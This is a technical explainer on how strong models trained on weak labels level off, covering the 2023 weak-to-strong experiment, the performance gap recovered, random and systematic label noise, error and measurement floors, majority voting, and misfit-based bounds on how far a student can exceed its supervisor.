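# Accuracy plateaus and noise floors when strong models train on weak labels

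## What are weak labels, and what does it mean for accuracy to level off?

Supervised training fits a model to examples paired with answers, called labels. A *weak label* is one that comes from a cheap source that often errs, such as a smaller model, a hurried person, or a set of software tests that misses some bugs. Many real labels are weak, although textbook accounts assume that labels are correct. The source of the labels is the *supervisor* (some papers write "teacher"), and the model that learns from them is the *student*.

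The outcome is hardest to predict when the student is more capable than its supervisor. Training pushes the student to reproduce the labels, including the mistakes, and a student that did so perfectly would be as accurate as the supervisor. But a large language model already has much relevant knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, so the weak labels may do little more than indicate which task to apply that knowledge to. The student's accuracy can settle between the supervisor's accuracy and the best the student could achieve, peak and then fall, or keep rising and falling throughout training.

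### The 2023 experiment

Most work on this question builds on an experiment at OpenAI. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied a future problem, how people can supervise models that outperform them, by using small models in place of the people. For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in two and fine-tuned a small pretrained model (trained it further on a narrow task) on the correct labels of the first half. This model, the supervisor, then labelled the second half, and they trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave an upper reference point called the *ceiling model*. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

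The experiment covered three kinds of task. The first consisted of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes/no questions and balanced so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Developers use such models to train chatbots, and the data came from ChatGPT's development.

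The yardstick throughout is *true accuracy*, the share of test items that a model answers correctly, judged by correct labels and not by weak ones. From three true accuracies Burns and colleagues computed the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. PGR is negative when the student does worse than the supervisor. In one of their side experiments, on image classification, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old network that was right on 56.6% of images. A student built on a much better vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9%, its ceiling, with correct ones. Its PGR was therefore 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. A second student, built on a less capable vision model, reached 60.7% against a ceiling of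 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The second student had the higher PGR but the lower accuracy, because PGR measures each student against its own ceiling. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's accuracy, because the gap between them is the divisor.

In the 2023 experiments, students beat their supervisors in virtually every pairing, but by very different margins. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (a model from 2019), plain training on the weak labels typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks (a PGR of about 50%). With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was nearer 25%, but an extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised it to nearly 80%. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and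 student were close in size. Results were worst in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, where PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%.

Those figures have since improved, though unevenly. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers who spent a week tuning known methods on chat preferences reached a PGR of 0.23, while a team of AI agents reached 0.97 on the same problem. The weak and strong models were both small, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The agents could also query the test score as often as they liked, so the results on other data are more reliable. The best method's PGR on other data was 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), and a trial on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 produced no statistically significant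 gain. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to select trustworthy weak labels, still describes the gap to models trained on correct labels as persistent.

### The parts of a training run

In one *training step*, the program takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the difference. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set. In the chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained for five epochs on 50,000 puzzles with weak labels, using a batch size of 32, so each epoch took roughly 1,560 steps. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the *learning rate* as the multiplier that controls how much each step changes the weights.

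A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training, and an accuracy curve is a series of test scores from successive checkpoints. The *seed* is the number that starts a run's random-number generator. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, the seed set the starting values of some newly added weights and the order of the training examples, while the data, recipe and number of steps stayed the same. *Early stopping* means ending a run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, once the score on held-out data stops improving. Burns and colleagues used it on the language tasks and measured the score against the weak labels, because they had in mind a situation where nobody has correct labels.

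### Agreement and true accuracy

That last choice matters because training directly improves agreement with the weak labels, and true accuracy is only a by-product. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 test items on a yes/no task and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. At an early checkpoint, the student matches 630 of the right labels and 120 of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the supervisor on 750 items, or 75%. Because there are only two possible answers, the student is also correct on the 180 items where it rejects a wrong label. Its true accuracy is therefore 630 + 180 = 810 items, or 81%. Several hundred steps later, it matches 665 of the right labels and 240 of the wrong ones. Agreement has risen to 90.5%, but true accuracy has fallen to 665 + 60 = 725 items, or 72.5%.

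The student gains a correct answer for each additional right label it matches and loses one for each additional wrong label it matches. Accuracy therefore falls as soon as the student picks up wrong labels faster than right ones, even if its overall agreement with the labels is still rising. At 100% agreement, the student in the example would be back at 70% accuracy, with a PGR of 0.

A student that made no errors would agree with this supervisor on exactly 700 items, so a student that agrees on more than 700 has copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. In reward modelling, the true accuracy of students far larger than their supervisors began to drop before the first epoch ended.

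### Random and systematic errors

How readily a student copies wrong labels depends on the kind of error. Label errors are *random* if, among inputs with the same correct label, each is equally likely to be mislabeled. For example, a supervisor might flip 30% of its yes/no labels at random. The student can't tell from a question whether its label was flipped, but across many similar questions about 70% of the labels are still correct. A student that learns the majority answer can therefore get all of those questions right.

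A *systematic label error* recurs on inputs of a certain kind. If three in every ten questions are long, a supervisor that gets every short question right and every long one wrong also scores 70%. But because length predicts the error, the student can learn to reproduce the wrong answers along with the right ones. Burns and colleagues made synthetic labels of equal accuracy, flipping random labels in one version and the labels of the longest prompts in another, and their students' results differed widely. A real small model's mistakes also depend on the input, so the researchers considered those mistakes much harder to deal with than uniform label noise.

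A developer therefore can't predict from a supervisor's accuracy alone what a student will learn from it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this exactly for linear models that fit their labels by least squares. Such a student's error equals the error it would make with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error has no effect on the student's. In the paper's example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the large component of the supervisors' error. In the second case it can, so training on weak labels leaves it worse than its supervisors.

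Whether an error is systematic therefore depends on the student. A richer model may easily learn a pattern that another model cannot express, so a bigger student is not automatically safer. The exact sum does not apply to fine-tuning a whole language model, which is not a linear procedure, but the equal-accuracy experiments of 2023 suggest the same conclusion.

### Two meanings of "noise floor"

Papers on weak labels use the phrase "noise floor" for two unrelated things. One is a limit on what training can achieve, as when *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that its student is eventually trapped by the noise floor of the weak labels. This report calls that limit the *error floor*, the level below which true error does not fall under a given supervisor and training procedure.

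Wen and colleagues also use the term for their trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain of half a point was "within the noise floor". They mean a *measurement floor*, the smallest difference in accuracy that an experimenter can tell apart from chance variation. A single comparison cannot show whether a gain that small is real.

*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count in images, uses the measurement floor to decide when two scores differ. Its developers ran every evaluation three times and estimated the standard deviation σ of a single score. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and the usual 95% criterion multiplies that by 1.96. With σ at 0.70 percentage points, the developers treat two single runs as different only if their scores are at least about 1.9 points apart, and they describe any smaller difference as flat.

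That calculation covers repeated tests of finished models, but retraining them adds more variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the choice of 1,000 test items implied an uncertainty of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs with different seeds was roughly twice as large.

The two floors also need different remedies. More test items and repeated runs lower the measurement floor but don't improve the student. Lowering the error floor requires better labels or a training procedure that leads the student to copy fewer of their mistakes.

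### Four curves

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which true accuracy, averaged over seeds and neighbouring checkpoints, no longer changes. The averaging is needed because any single curve fluctuates. Burns and colleagues describe some of their chess curves as flat, but those curves are plotted against student size rather than training time. They show that making the student bigger brought no gain with the weakest supervisors. They don't show whether any one student had finished learning.

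The simplest shape is a rise followed by a level line. Yao and colleagues derived it for a simplified student that starts near the right solution, as pretraining is supposed to ensure. Up to a term that vanishes in high dimensions, they bound its expected squared distance from the truth after T steps by

rᵀ · D₀ + (1 − rᵀ) · D∞

where r is slightly below 1, D₀ is the bound at the start and D∞ the level at the end. As T grows, the weight shifts from D₀ to D∞, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. D∞ increases with the supervisor's systematic bias and with the learning rate, so the labels are not the only thing that determines where the line comes to rest. A flat curve can also have a duller cause: a schedule that shrinks the learning rate towards zero will flatten almost anything.

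In the second shape, accuracy peaks and then declines, as in the worked example above. Yao and colleagues describe a slow version, in which a student that has overtaken its supervisor falls back towards the supervisor's level if training goes on too long. The curve is nearly flat at its peak, so a run that ends there looks the same as one that has reached a plateau, and only further training would distinguish them.

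The third is steady fluctuation within a band. Yao and colleagues took 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of one language model, Pythia-6.9B, and 317 from another, OLMo-7B, and trained a student from each on labels from a supervisor with about a billion parameters. Accuracy was poor for the earliest checkpoints, improved for later ones, and then fluctuated without a trend. They interpret the band as a sign of the error floor, but their evidence is not enough to support this, for two reasons. First, they plot accuracy against pretraining progress, so each point is a separate student and the results don't show how accuracy changes during training on weak labels. Second, some fluctuation would appear in any case, since nearby checkpoints of a single run score differently by chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of uncertainty in language model evaluation, estimates this *checkpoint noise*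 from the last few checkpoints of a run.

Finally, accuracy can look flat while it is still rising slowly. If it climbs by a tenth of a point every hundred steps and the measurement floor is two points, comparing two single checkpoints won't reveal the gain unless they are at least 2,000 steps apart. Weak feedback can make the rise even harder to see. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and a checker rewards those it accepts. The relevant measure of the checker is *Youden's index J*, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the average reward as the true-positive rate minus J times the share of wrong answers, so the reward curve's slope is J times the accuracy curve's slope. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. When the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 40%, the average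 reward rises from 0.60 to 0.66, a gain of 0.06, compared with 0.10 under a perfect checker.

The same theory predicts that wrong answers eventually disappear whenever J is above zero. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checks this prediction using software tests that let some faulty programs pass. In one of three families of training runs, the share of these false positives drifted downwards, as predicted. In the other two, it stayed flat, even when training continued to twice the length. This result is equally consistent with a true plateau and with a decline too slow for the experiment to detect.

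## When do wrong labels set a floor under the error?

A student can average out random label errors but may learn systematic ones, so the type of error can matter more than the error rate. An adversary who chooses which yes/no labels to flip can force the student to an error of 5% by flipping slightly more than 2.5% of them. When the flips are random, a student with enough data can overcome a flip rate of 30%.

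### Labels flipped at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed the simplest case. A rule gives every input a correct label, yes or no. Before the learner sees the labels, each one is independently reversed with the same probability, r. This probability must be below one half, because at one half the labels contain no information about the rule, and above one half they fit the opposite rule better.

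Suppose a student has a true error of e. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations. Either the label is right and the student is wrong, which has probability (1 − r)e, or the label is wrong and the student is right, which has probability r(1 − e). Adding the two gives

disagreement = r + (1 − 2r)e

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, draws two consequences from this formula. Because 1 − 2r is positive, a student with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement, so noisy labels rank students in the same order as correct labels would, even if none of the students is perfect. The formula also implies that a perfect student still disagrees with a share r of the labels.

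With r = 0.3 and e = 0.05, the disagreement is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. The student matches only 68% of the noisy labels, although it is right on 95% of the items. A perfect student would match 70%. A learner can ignore the noise, minimise its disagreement with the labels, and still find the best classifier, a property that *Label Noise* (2024) calls *immunity*.

### The price in data

Random flips do slow learning. In the example, a five-point difference in true accuracy produces only a two-point difference in agreement with the noisy labels, so the learner needs more examples to detect it.

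Angluin and Laird worked out how many are enough. Their learner chooses from N candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. In Diochnos's version of the theorem, its true error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2r)²)

The proof compares the correct rule with bad rules, meaning those with a true error of ε or more. The correct rule has an expected disagreement of r with the labels, and a bad rule has at least r + ε(1 − 2r), so the gap between them is at least ε(1 − 2r). If the sample is large enough to estimate every rule's disagreement to within half of that gap, no bad rule will have the lowest measured disagreement. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At r = 0.3 the gap is 0.4 times as wide as it is with correct labels, so the proof requires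 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many examples. At r = 0.4 the factor is 25, and at r = 0.45 it is 100.

For a million candidate rules, a target error of 5% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 15,300 examples when r is close to zero and 95,600 when r is 0.3. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. With perfect labels, a single disagreement eliminates a candidate, and about 370 examples are enough by a simpler argument that Angluin and Laird also describe. The 6.25-fold difference between the formula's two results therefore understates how much a learner might reduce the number of examples by having perfect labels. Laird later proved a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

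Some of the theorem's assumptions are easy to relax. For an infinite set of rules, a measure of the set's complexity replaces the logarithm of N. The learner also needs an upper limit on r, but it can estimate one from the data, because the best rule's disagreement approaches r as the sample grows. The search is a bigger obstacle, because Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general. Training a neural network is a different procedure, and a large network can memorise the flipped labels in a finite training set, which is one reason accuracy can fall late in training.

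The training method can create an error floor even when the label errors are purely random. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated two overlapping classes, one nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the training labels. The best possible classifier has an error of 7.0%. A support vector machine approached that figure as the training set grew, and so did a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among similar training examples and used more neighbours as the set grew. The third method, linear discriminant analysis, was the most accurate of the three when trained on correct labels, but with noisy labels its error levelled off above 7.0%. It models each class as a single bell-shaped cloud, and after the flips neither set of labelled examples has that shape. The flips also raise the apparent share of the rare class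 from 10% to 34%. In theory, linear discriminant analysis avoids this gap only when the two classes are equally common, apart from rare coincidences.

### Unequal flip rates

Labellers often mislabel one class more than the other. Suppose a bug checker misses 40% of faulty programs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If a program is faulty with probability p, given what the student can observe, the checker labels it faulty with probability 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.5p. The slope, 0.5, is Youden's index J for the checker. When both flip rates equal r, J is the factor 1 − 2r.

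A student that matches the likelier label calls the program faulty only when 0.1 + 0.5p exceeds one half, which means when p exceeds 0.8. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), give the general threshold as

(1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

where ρ₊ is the share of positives that the supervisor labels negative and ρ₋ the share of negatives that it labels positive. In the example, the student wrongly passes every program whose chance of being faulty is between 50% and 80%, and more data from the same checker will not change this. Programs whose status is certain from the input cause no trouble as long as both flip rates are below one half. If the checker overlooked 60% of faulty programs, the threshold would be 1.33, which no probability can reach, and the student would call every program sound.

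The labels would still contain useful information in that case, since J would be 0.3. The remedy is to move the cut-off on the student's predicted label probability from one half to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is 0.35 for the first checker and 0.25 for the second. Natarajan and colleagues obtain the same effect by weighting mistakes on the two labels differently in training. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods were over 88% accurate. According to *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019), a neural network trained on enough noisy data, with the right threshold, also approaches the performance of one trained on correct labels.

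Setting the cut-off requires the flip rates, which are often unknown. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that without these rates, the noisy data determine the best classifier only if there are exactly two classes and they are equally common. The bug checker example suggests why balance helps. If half of the programs are faulty, the checker labels 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% as faulty, which is also the right cut-off.

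Another option is to optimise a different measure. According to *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), a learner can optimise balanced error (the average of the error rates on the two classes) or AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative) without knowing the flip rates.

### More than two answers

When there are many possible answers, most of the labels can be wrong without misleading the student, as long as the correct answer remains the most common label for inputs of its kind. For wrong labels spread evenly over the other answers, *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) gives the condition as an error rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and 80% of the labels wrong, the correct answer still gets 20% of the labels, while each wrong answer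 gets about 9%.

Errors are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose a supervisor picks the right chess move in 40% of positions of a certain type but picks one tempting wrong move in 45% of them. A student that learns the most common label will always choose the tempting move. The supervisor is wrong more than half the time in both examples, but the student learns the wrong answer only in the second, even though the labels there are more accurate.

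### Errors that depend on the input

Label errors may also be more common on inputs that are harder to label, such as blurred images and ambiguous questions. This doesn't create a floor by itself. Cannings and colleagues showed that if the flip rate varies with the input but not with the correct class, and stays below one half everywhere, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true labels. If the flip rate is at most ρ, a classifier's excess error on true labels (its error above the best possible) is at most its excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2ρ. When ρ is 45%, this bound allows the excess on true labels to be up to ten times the excess on noisy labels.

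Wrong labels set a floor under the error when they outnumber right ones for some kinds of input. The table compares four hypothetical supervisors, each wrong 30% of the time, on a yes/no task in which every input has a definite answer. The last column gives the error of a student that has unlimited data and learns the majority label for each kind of input.

| Where the supervisor errs | Error in the labels | Student's error |
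|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time on every input | 30% | 0% |
| 45% of the time on half of the inputs, 15% on the rest | 30% | 0% |
| Always on 30% of the inputs, never on the rest | 30% | 30% |
| 60% of the time on 40% of the inputs, 10% on the rest | 30% | 40% |

The fourth student is less accurate than its supervisor. On the difficult 40% of inputs, the supervisor is still right two times in five, but the student learns the majority answer and is always wrong.

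Diochnos gives two results that show how much the placement of errors matters. In one, each item is selected at random with a fixed probability below one half, and an adversary decides whether to flip each selected label. The adversary can't make learning any harder than flipping all the selected labels would, because each label it leaves correct lowers the true rule's count of disagreements by one and any bad rule's count by at most one.

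In the other case, the adversary sees the whole dataset and chooses which labels to corrupt. The learner's rules assign one answer to each group of inputs. The adversary picks groups that make up about 5% of all inputs and flips just over half of the labels in each. This corrupts slightly more than 2.5% of all labels, and a learner that minimises disagreements with the labels will give the wrong answer for all of those groups.

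No adversary is needed if the supervisor is itself a model. Diochnos notes that labels from a previously trained model may be wrong more than half of the time in some parts of the input space. A model that always gives its most likely answer is a fixed function of the input, like the third supervisor in the table, so it will repeat any mistake each time it gets the same question.

The disagreement formula shows why this is so different from random noise. Let s be the supervisor's error, e the student's error, and b the share of items on which both are wrong. On a yes/no task, the two disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so

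disagreement = s + e − 2b

If the supervisor's errors are random, the student can't predict them, so the two are wrong together only by coincidence. Then b equals s × e, and the formula reduces to s + (1 − 2s)e, as before. If the errors are systematic, the student can learn to copy them. Each mistake it copies raises e and b by the same amount and lowers disagreement by that amount.

If the student can represent the supervisor's function, it gets the lowest training loss by copying that function, including its mistakes. Additional items labelled by the same supervisor only specify the function more precisely. They can't average out the mistakes, which therefore set a floor under the student's error.

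However, a supervisor's fixed mistakes act like random flips if they follow no pattern in the features the student uses. They average out over inputs that the student treats alike, unless it memorises individual items. A student that could copy its supervisor also does not always do so. Pretraining and early stopping can keep its training loss well above the minimum, which helps explain why the students in the 2023 experiments outperformed their supervisors.

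A better algorithm cannot remove the floor in general, because different true answers can produce the same noisy labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves this with two cases involving the same kind of input. In the first, the correct answer is yes 71.4% of the time, and the supervisor changes 30% of those yeses to noes. In the second, the correct answer is yes only 28.6% of the time, and the supervisor changes 30% of the noes to yeses. Half of the labels are yes in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart from the labels, however many it has, although the best answer is yes in the first case and no in the second.

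Their theorem concerns the excess error above the best possible classifier. If the two flip rates at any input can add up to as much as ρ, no method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee an expected excess below ρ/16, whatever the sample size. They also proved that minimising disagreement with the noisy labels keeps the excess below 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. For ρ = 0.1, these limits are about 0.6% and 30%. The lower limit describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict the floor under a particular supervisor. It does rule out a general-purpose correction that needs neither correct labels nor further assumptions about the errors.

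### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels distort measured accuracy even if training has gone perfectly. On a yes/no test with random label errors at rate t, a student with a true error of e has an expected score of

1 − t − (1 − 2t)e

If a fraction t of the test labels are wrong, measured accuracy is capped at 1 − t. With 5% wrong labels, a perfect student scores 95%, and one that is right on 98% of items scores 93.2%. A student whose accuracy levels off just below 95% on such a test may therefore have almost no errors left to correct.

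Wrong test labels also shrink the measured differences between students. At t = 0.05, a two-point gap shrinks to 1.8 points, which hardly matters. At t = 0.3, it shrinks to 0.8 points, and detecting it takes roughly 6.25 times as many test items, for the same reason that training takes more examples. Whatever their effect on the error floor, wrong test labels therefore increase the smallest difference that a test set of a given size can detect.

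If t is known, solving the formula for e recovers the true error. A score of 68% at t = 0.3 implies an error of (0.32 − 0.30)/0.4 = 5%. But this correction is sensitive to t. If the real rate of wrong test labels were 28%, the same score would imply an error of about 9%.

The cap and the correction both assume that the student's errors are unrelated to those in the test labels. If the same supervisor labelled the training and test sets, a student can exceed the cap by copying the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose 5% of the test labels are wrong and a student scores 97%. Apart from sampling error, it must have matched at least two-fifths of the wrong labels, so it is wrong on at least 2% of the items. Such a test can also rank students in the wrong order, because copying more of the supervisor's mistakes raises a student's score.

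### Several labels per item

A common remedy is to collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote. If each label is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong 21.6% of the time, the majority of five 16.3%, and the majority of eleven 7.8%. On a test set, repeated labels raise the cap on the measured score accordingly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, also recommend repeated labels to reduce the error that even an ideal classifier could not avoid.

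Repeated labels may not be the best use of a training budget. In Angluin and Laird's formula, taking the majority vote of three labels per item lowers the noise factor from 6.25 to about 3.1, but each item needs three labels, so the total number of labels rises by nearly half. When unlabelled items are plentiful and the errors are random, labelling new items once requires fewer labels under the formula. Voting makes more sense when items are scarce or when the test set has to be accurate.

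Cheng and Duchi (2026) give a stronger argument for voting in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. The classical theory assumes that the learner minimises its number of disagreements with the labels. In practice, training minimises a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, and the model may be unable to represent the best classifier's probabilities exactly. Cheng and Duchi prove that, under these conditions, aggregated labels can lead to the best classifier where single labels fail.

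One of their examples is learning to rank three or more items from pairwise comparisons. For the ranking criterion they study, no convex surrogate loss applied to single comparisons is guaranteed to produce the right order. If each input has at least as many comparisons as items to rank, minimizing squared error on the combined results produces the right order, given enough data. For classification, they show that majority voting makes almost any reasonable surrogate loss work as the number of labels per item grows. The linear discriminant method's lasting gap has the same kind of cause, because its model fits noisy labels poorly. Majority voting would remove that gap too if it removed the flipped labels.

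These results assume that, given the input, the labels for an item are independent draws from one distribution. As more labels are added, the vote converges on the most common label, whether or not it is correct. If each labeller has a 60% chance of being wrong about a yes/no question, the majority of eleven is wrong 75% of the time, and a larger panel is wrong more often.

Shared mistakes also limit how much voting can reduce the error across a whole dataset. Suppose every labeller is wrong 30% of the time. They all give the same wrong answer to trick questions, which make up 10% of the data, and they err independently at a rate of 22.2% on the rest. As the number of labellers grows, the error of the majority vote falls from 30% towards 10%, but no lower. The remaining errors are systematic, so a student that can recognise the trick questions will learn the wrong answers to them.

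The gain from extra labels therefore depends on where they come from. A deterministic model returns the same label every time, and sampling a model's answers at random recovers only the answer it gives most often. Labels from a different model help on the items where the two models' mistakes differ. Unanimous agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct if the labellers are likely to make the same mistake. Measuring how often they do requires correct labels for at least a sample of the items.

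## How far above its supervisor can a student finish?

A student that can't represent some of its supervisor's fixed mistakes won't reproduce them, so it may finish with a lower error than its supervisor even after fitting the weak labels as closely as it can. Most of the theory on the size of this gain is about regression, where a model outputs a number and its error is the average squared difference between that number and the correct one.

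### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, related the gain to the disagreement that remains between student and supervisor at the end of training. They call this remaining disagreement the *misfit* and measure it as the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. Their bound is

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

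For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the fully trained student differs from the supervisor by 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.08.

The proof treats every function as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their outputs. The bound requires the set of functions the student can learn to contain the true function f and to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The supervisor w usually lies outside this set. Training on the weak labels takes the student to s, the point in the set closest to w.

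Since s and f both belong to the set, so does the line between them. Moving a fraction t of the way from s to f changes the squared distance to w by

t²‖f − s‖² − 2t⟨w − s, f − s⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two directions form an angle below 90°. The change can't be negative, because s is already the closest point. For very small t the second term dominates, so the inner product must be zero or negative, and the angle at s between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90°. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two:

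‖w − f‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − f‖²

The three terms are the supervisor's error, the misfit and the student's error, in that order.

If the student's functions form a linear subspace, the angle is exactly 90° and the bound becomes an equality. Suppose the true function is a straight line, and the supervisor's output is that line plus a constant offset, which adds 0.08 to its error, and a rapid wiggle, which adds 0.12. A student that can only fit straight lines reproduces the offset. If the wiggle has no linear trend, the student doesn't reproduce it, and the student's error is exactly 0.08.

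Disagreement counts toward the student's gain over its supervisor only if it remains after full training. An untrained student disagrees with its supervisor too, often by a lot, but it isn't at the closest point, so the argument about the angle doesn't apply to it.

### Which assumptions real networks break

Training all of a network's layers doesn't search a convex set, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of any single network of the same size. Training only a final linear layer on fixed features does search a convex set, but Moniri and Hassani point out in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains in 2023 when they updated the features too. Convexity may matter less than the proof suggests, because Charikar and colleagues simulated three non-convex cases, each applying a nonlinear function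 to the linear layer's output, and the gain still closely matched the misfit.

The assumption that the student can represent the truth matters more. In the main simulations, an 8-layer network learned from a 2-layer one, and the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When the researchers swapped the two networks, the misfit instead measured how much error the student had added. The same reversal happened without the swap when pretraining data were scarce, because the larger network then learned the worse representation. A large misfit therefore indicates a large gain only if the student has the better representation.

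Another version of the bound covers a student that learns from n weak labels and whose best possible function is a squared distance ε from the truth. It adds error terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4), which both shrink slowly. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, already larger than the 0.08 in the example. Halving the n^(−1/4) term takes sixteen times as many labels.

The remaining restriction on the misfit bound is that it assumes squared loss. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the bound to a wider class of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a version for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability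 distribution is from another, but it needs an extra assumption about the models' confidence.

For classification, Yao, Yang and colleagues proved a weaker, two-sided bound. The student's error, also measured by this divergence, differs from the supervisor's by at most C√D, where D is the disagreement between the two models and C is a constant. A student that closely imitates its supervisor must therefore have a similar error, but the bound doesn't determine whether that error is higher or lower.

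The same uncertainty applies to accuracy on yes/no questions. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the items and the student disagrees with it on 12%. Each disagreement either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so the student's error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. The best case, 8%, corresponds to the 0.08 that was the worst case under the regression theorem.

### How much can a poor supervisor's student improve?

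The misfit bound is an upper limit on the student's error, and on its own it allows the error to be zero. Medvedev and colleagues proved a lower limit for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the second. In their setup, the supervisor has few units and reaches the lowest error those units allow, while the student has many more units and sees only the supervisor's outputs. They scale the task so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. If the supervisor's error is L, then

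student error ≥ ¼ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾ L²

So the student's error can fall to the order of the supervisor's error squared, but no lower. The first expression gives the following limits.

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error | Largest share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 28% |

A student can remove nearly all of its supervisor's remaining error when the supervisor is good, but it can't become good itself if the supervisor is barely better than outputting zero.

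The limit depends on a property that the paper calls *shrinking optimality*, which means that scaling a trained model's outputs down towards zero never brings them closer to the function it was trained on. Models that start from zero and follow the gradient have this property, whatever their features and whenever training stops. Such a model must lie inside the ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to its training target. The supervisor therefore lies in the ball between zero and the truth, and the student lies in the smaller ball between zero and the supervisor. The supervisor's squared length is at most 1 − L, so a supervisor with a large error has outputs of small average size. Its student's ball is then also small and far from the truth. The squared shortest distance from that ball to the truth is the first expression above.

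The error still has a lower limit when a second student trains on the first one's outputs, and a third on the second's. Medvedev and colleagues proved that for a chain of any length, the error stays above (1 − √(1 − L))², which is at least L²/4, where L is the supervisor's error. With a supervisor error of 0.5, the lower limit is 0.19 for a single student and 0.086 for a chain.

Students can come close to the quadratic limit. In simulations of linear networks, the lowest student error was about 1.12 times the supervisor's error to the power 2.03. For networks with a standard nonlinear activation, the exponent was 1.85. These figures depend on stopping each run when the student's error is lowest, because a student of this kind eventually copies its supervisor exactly.

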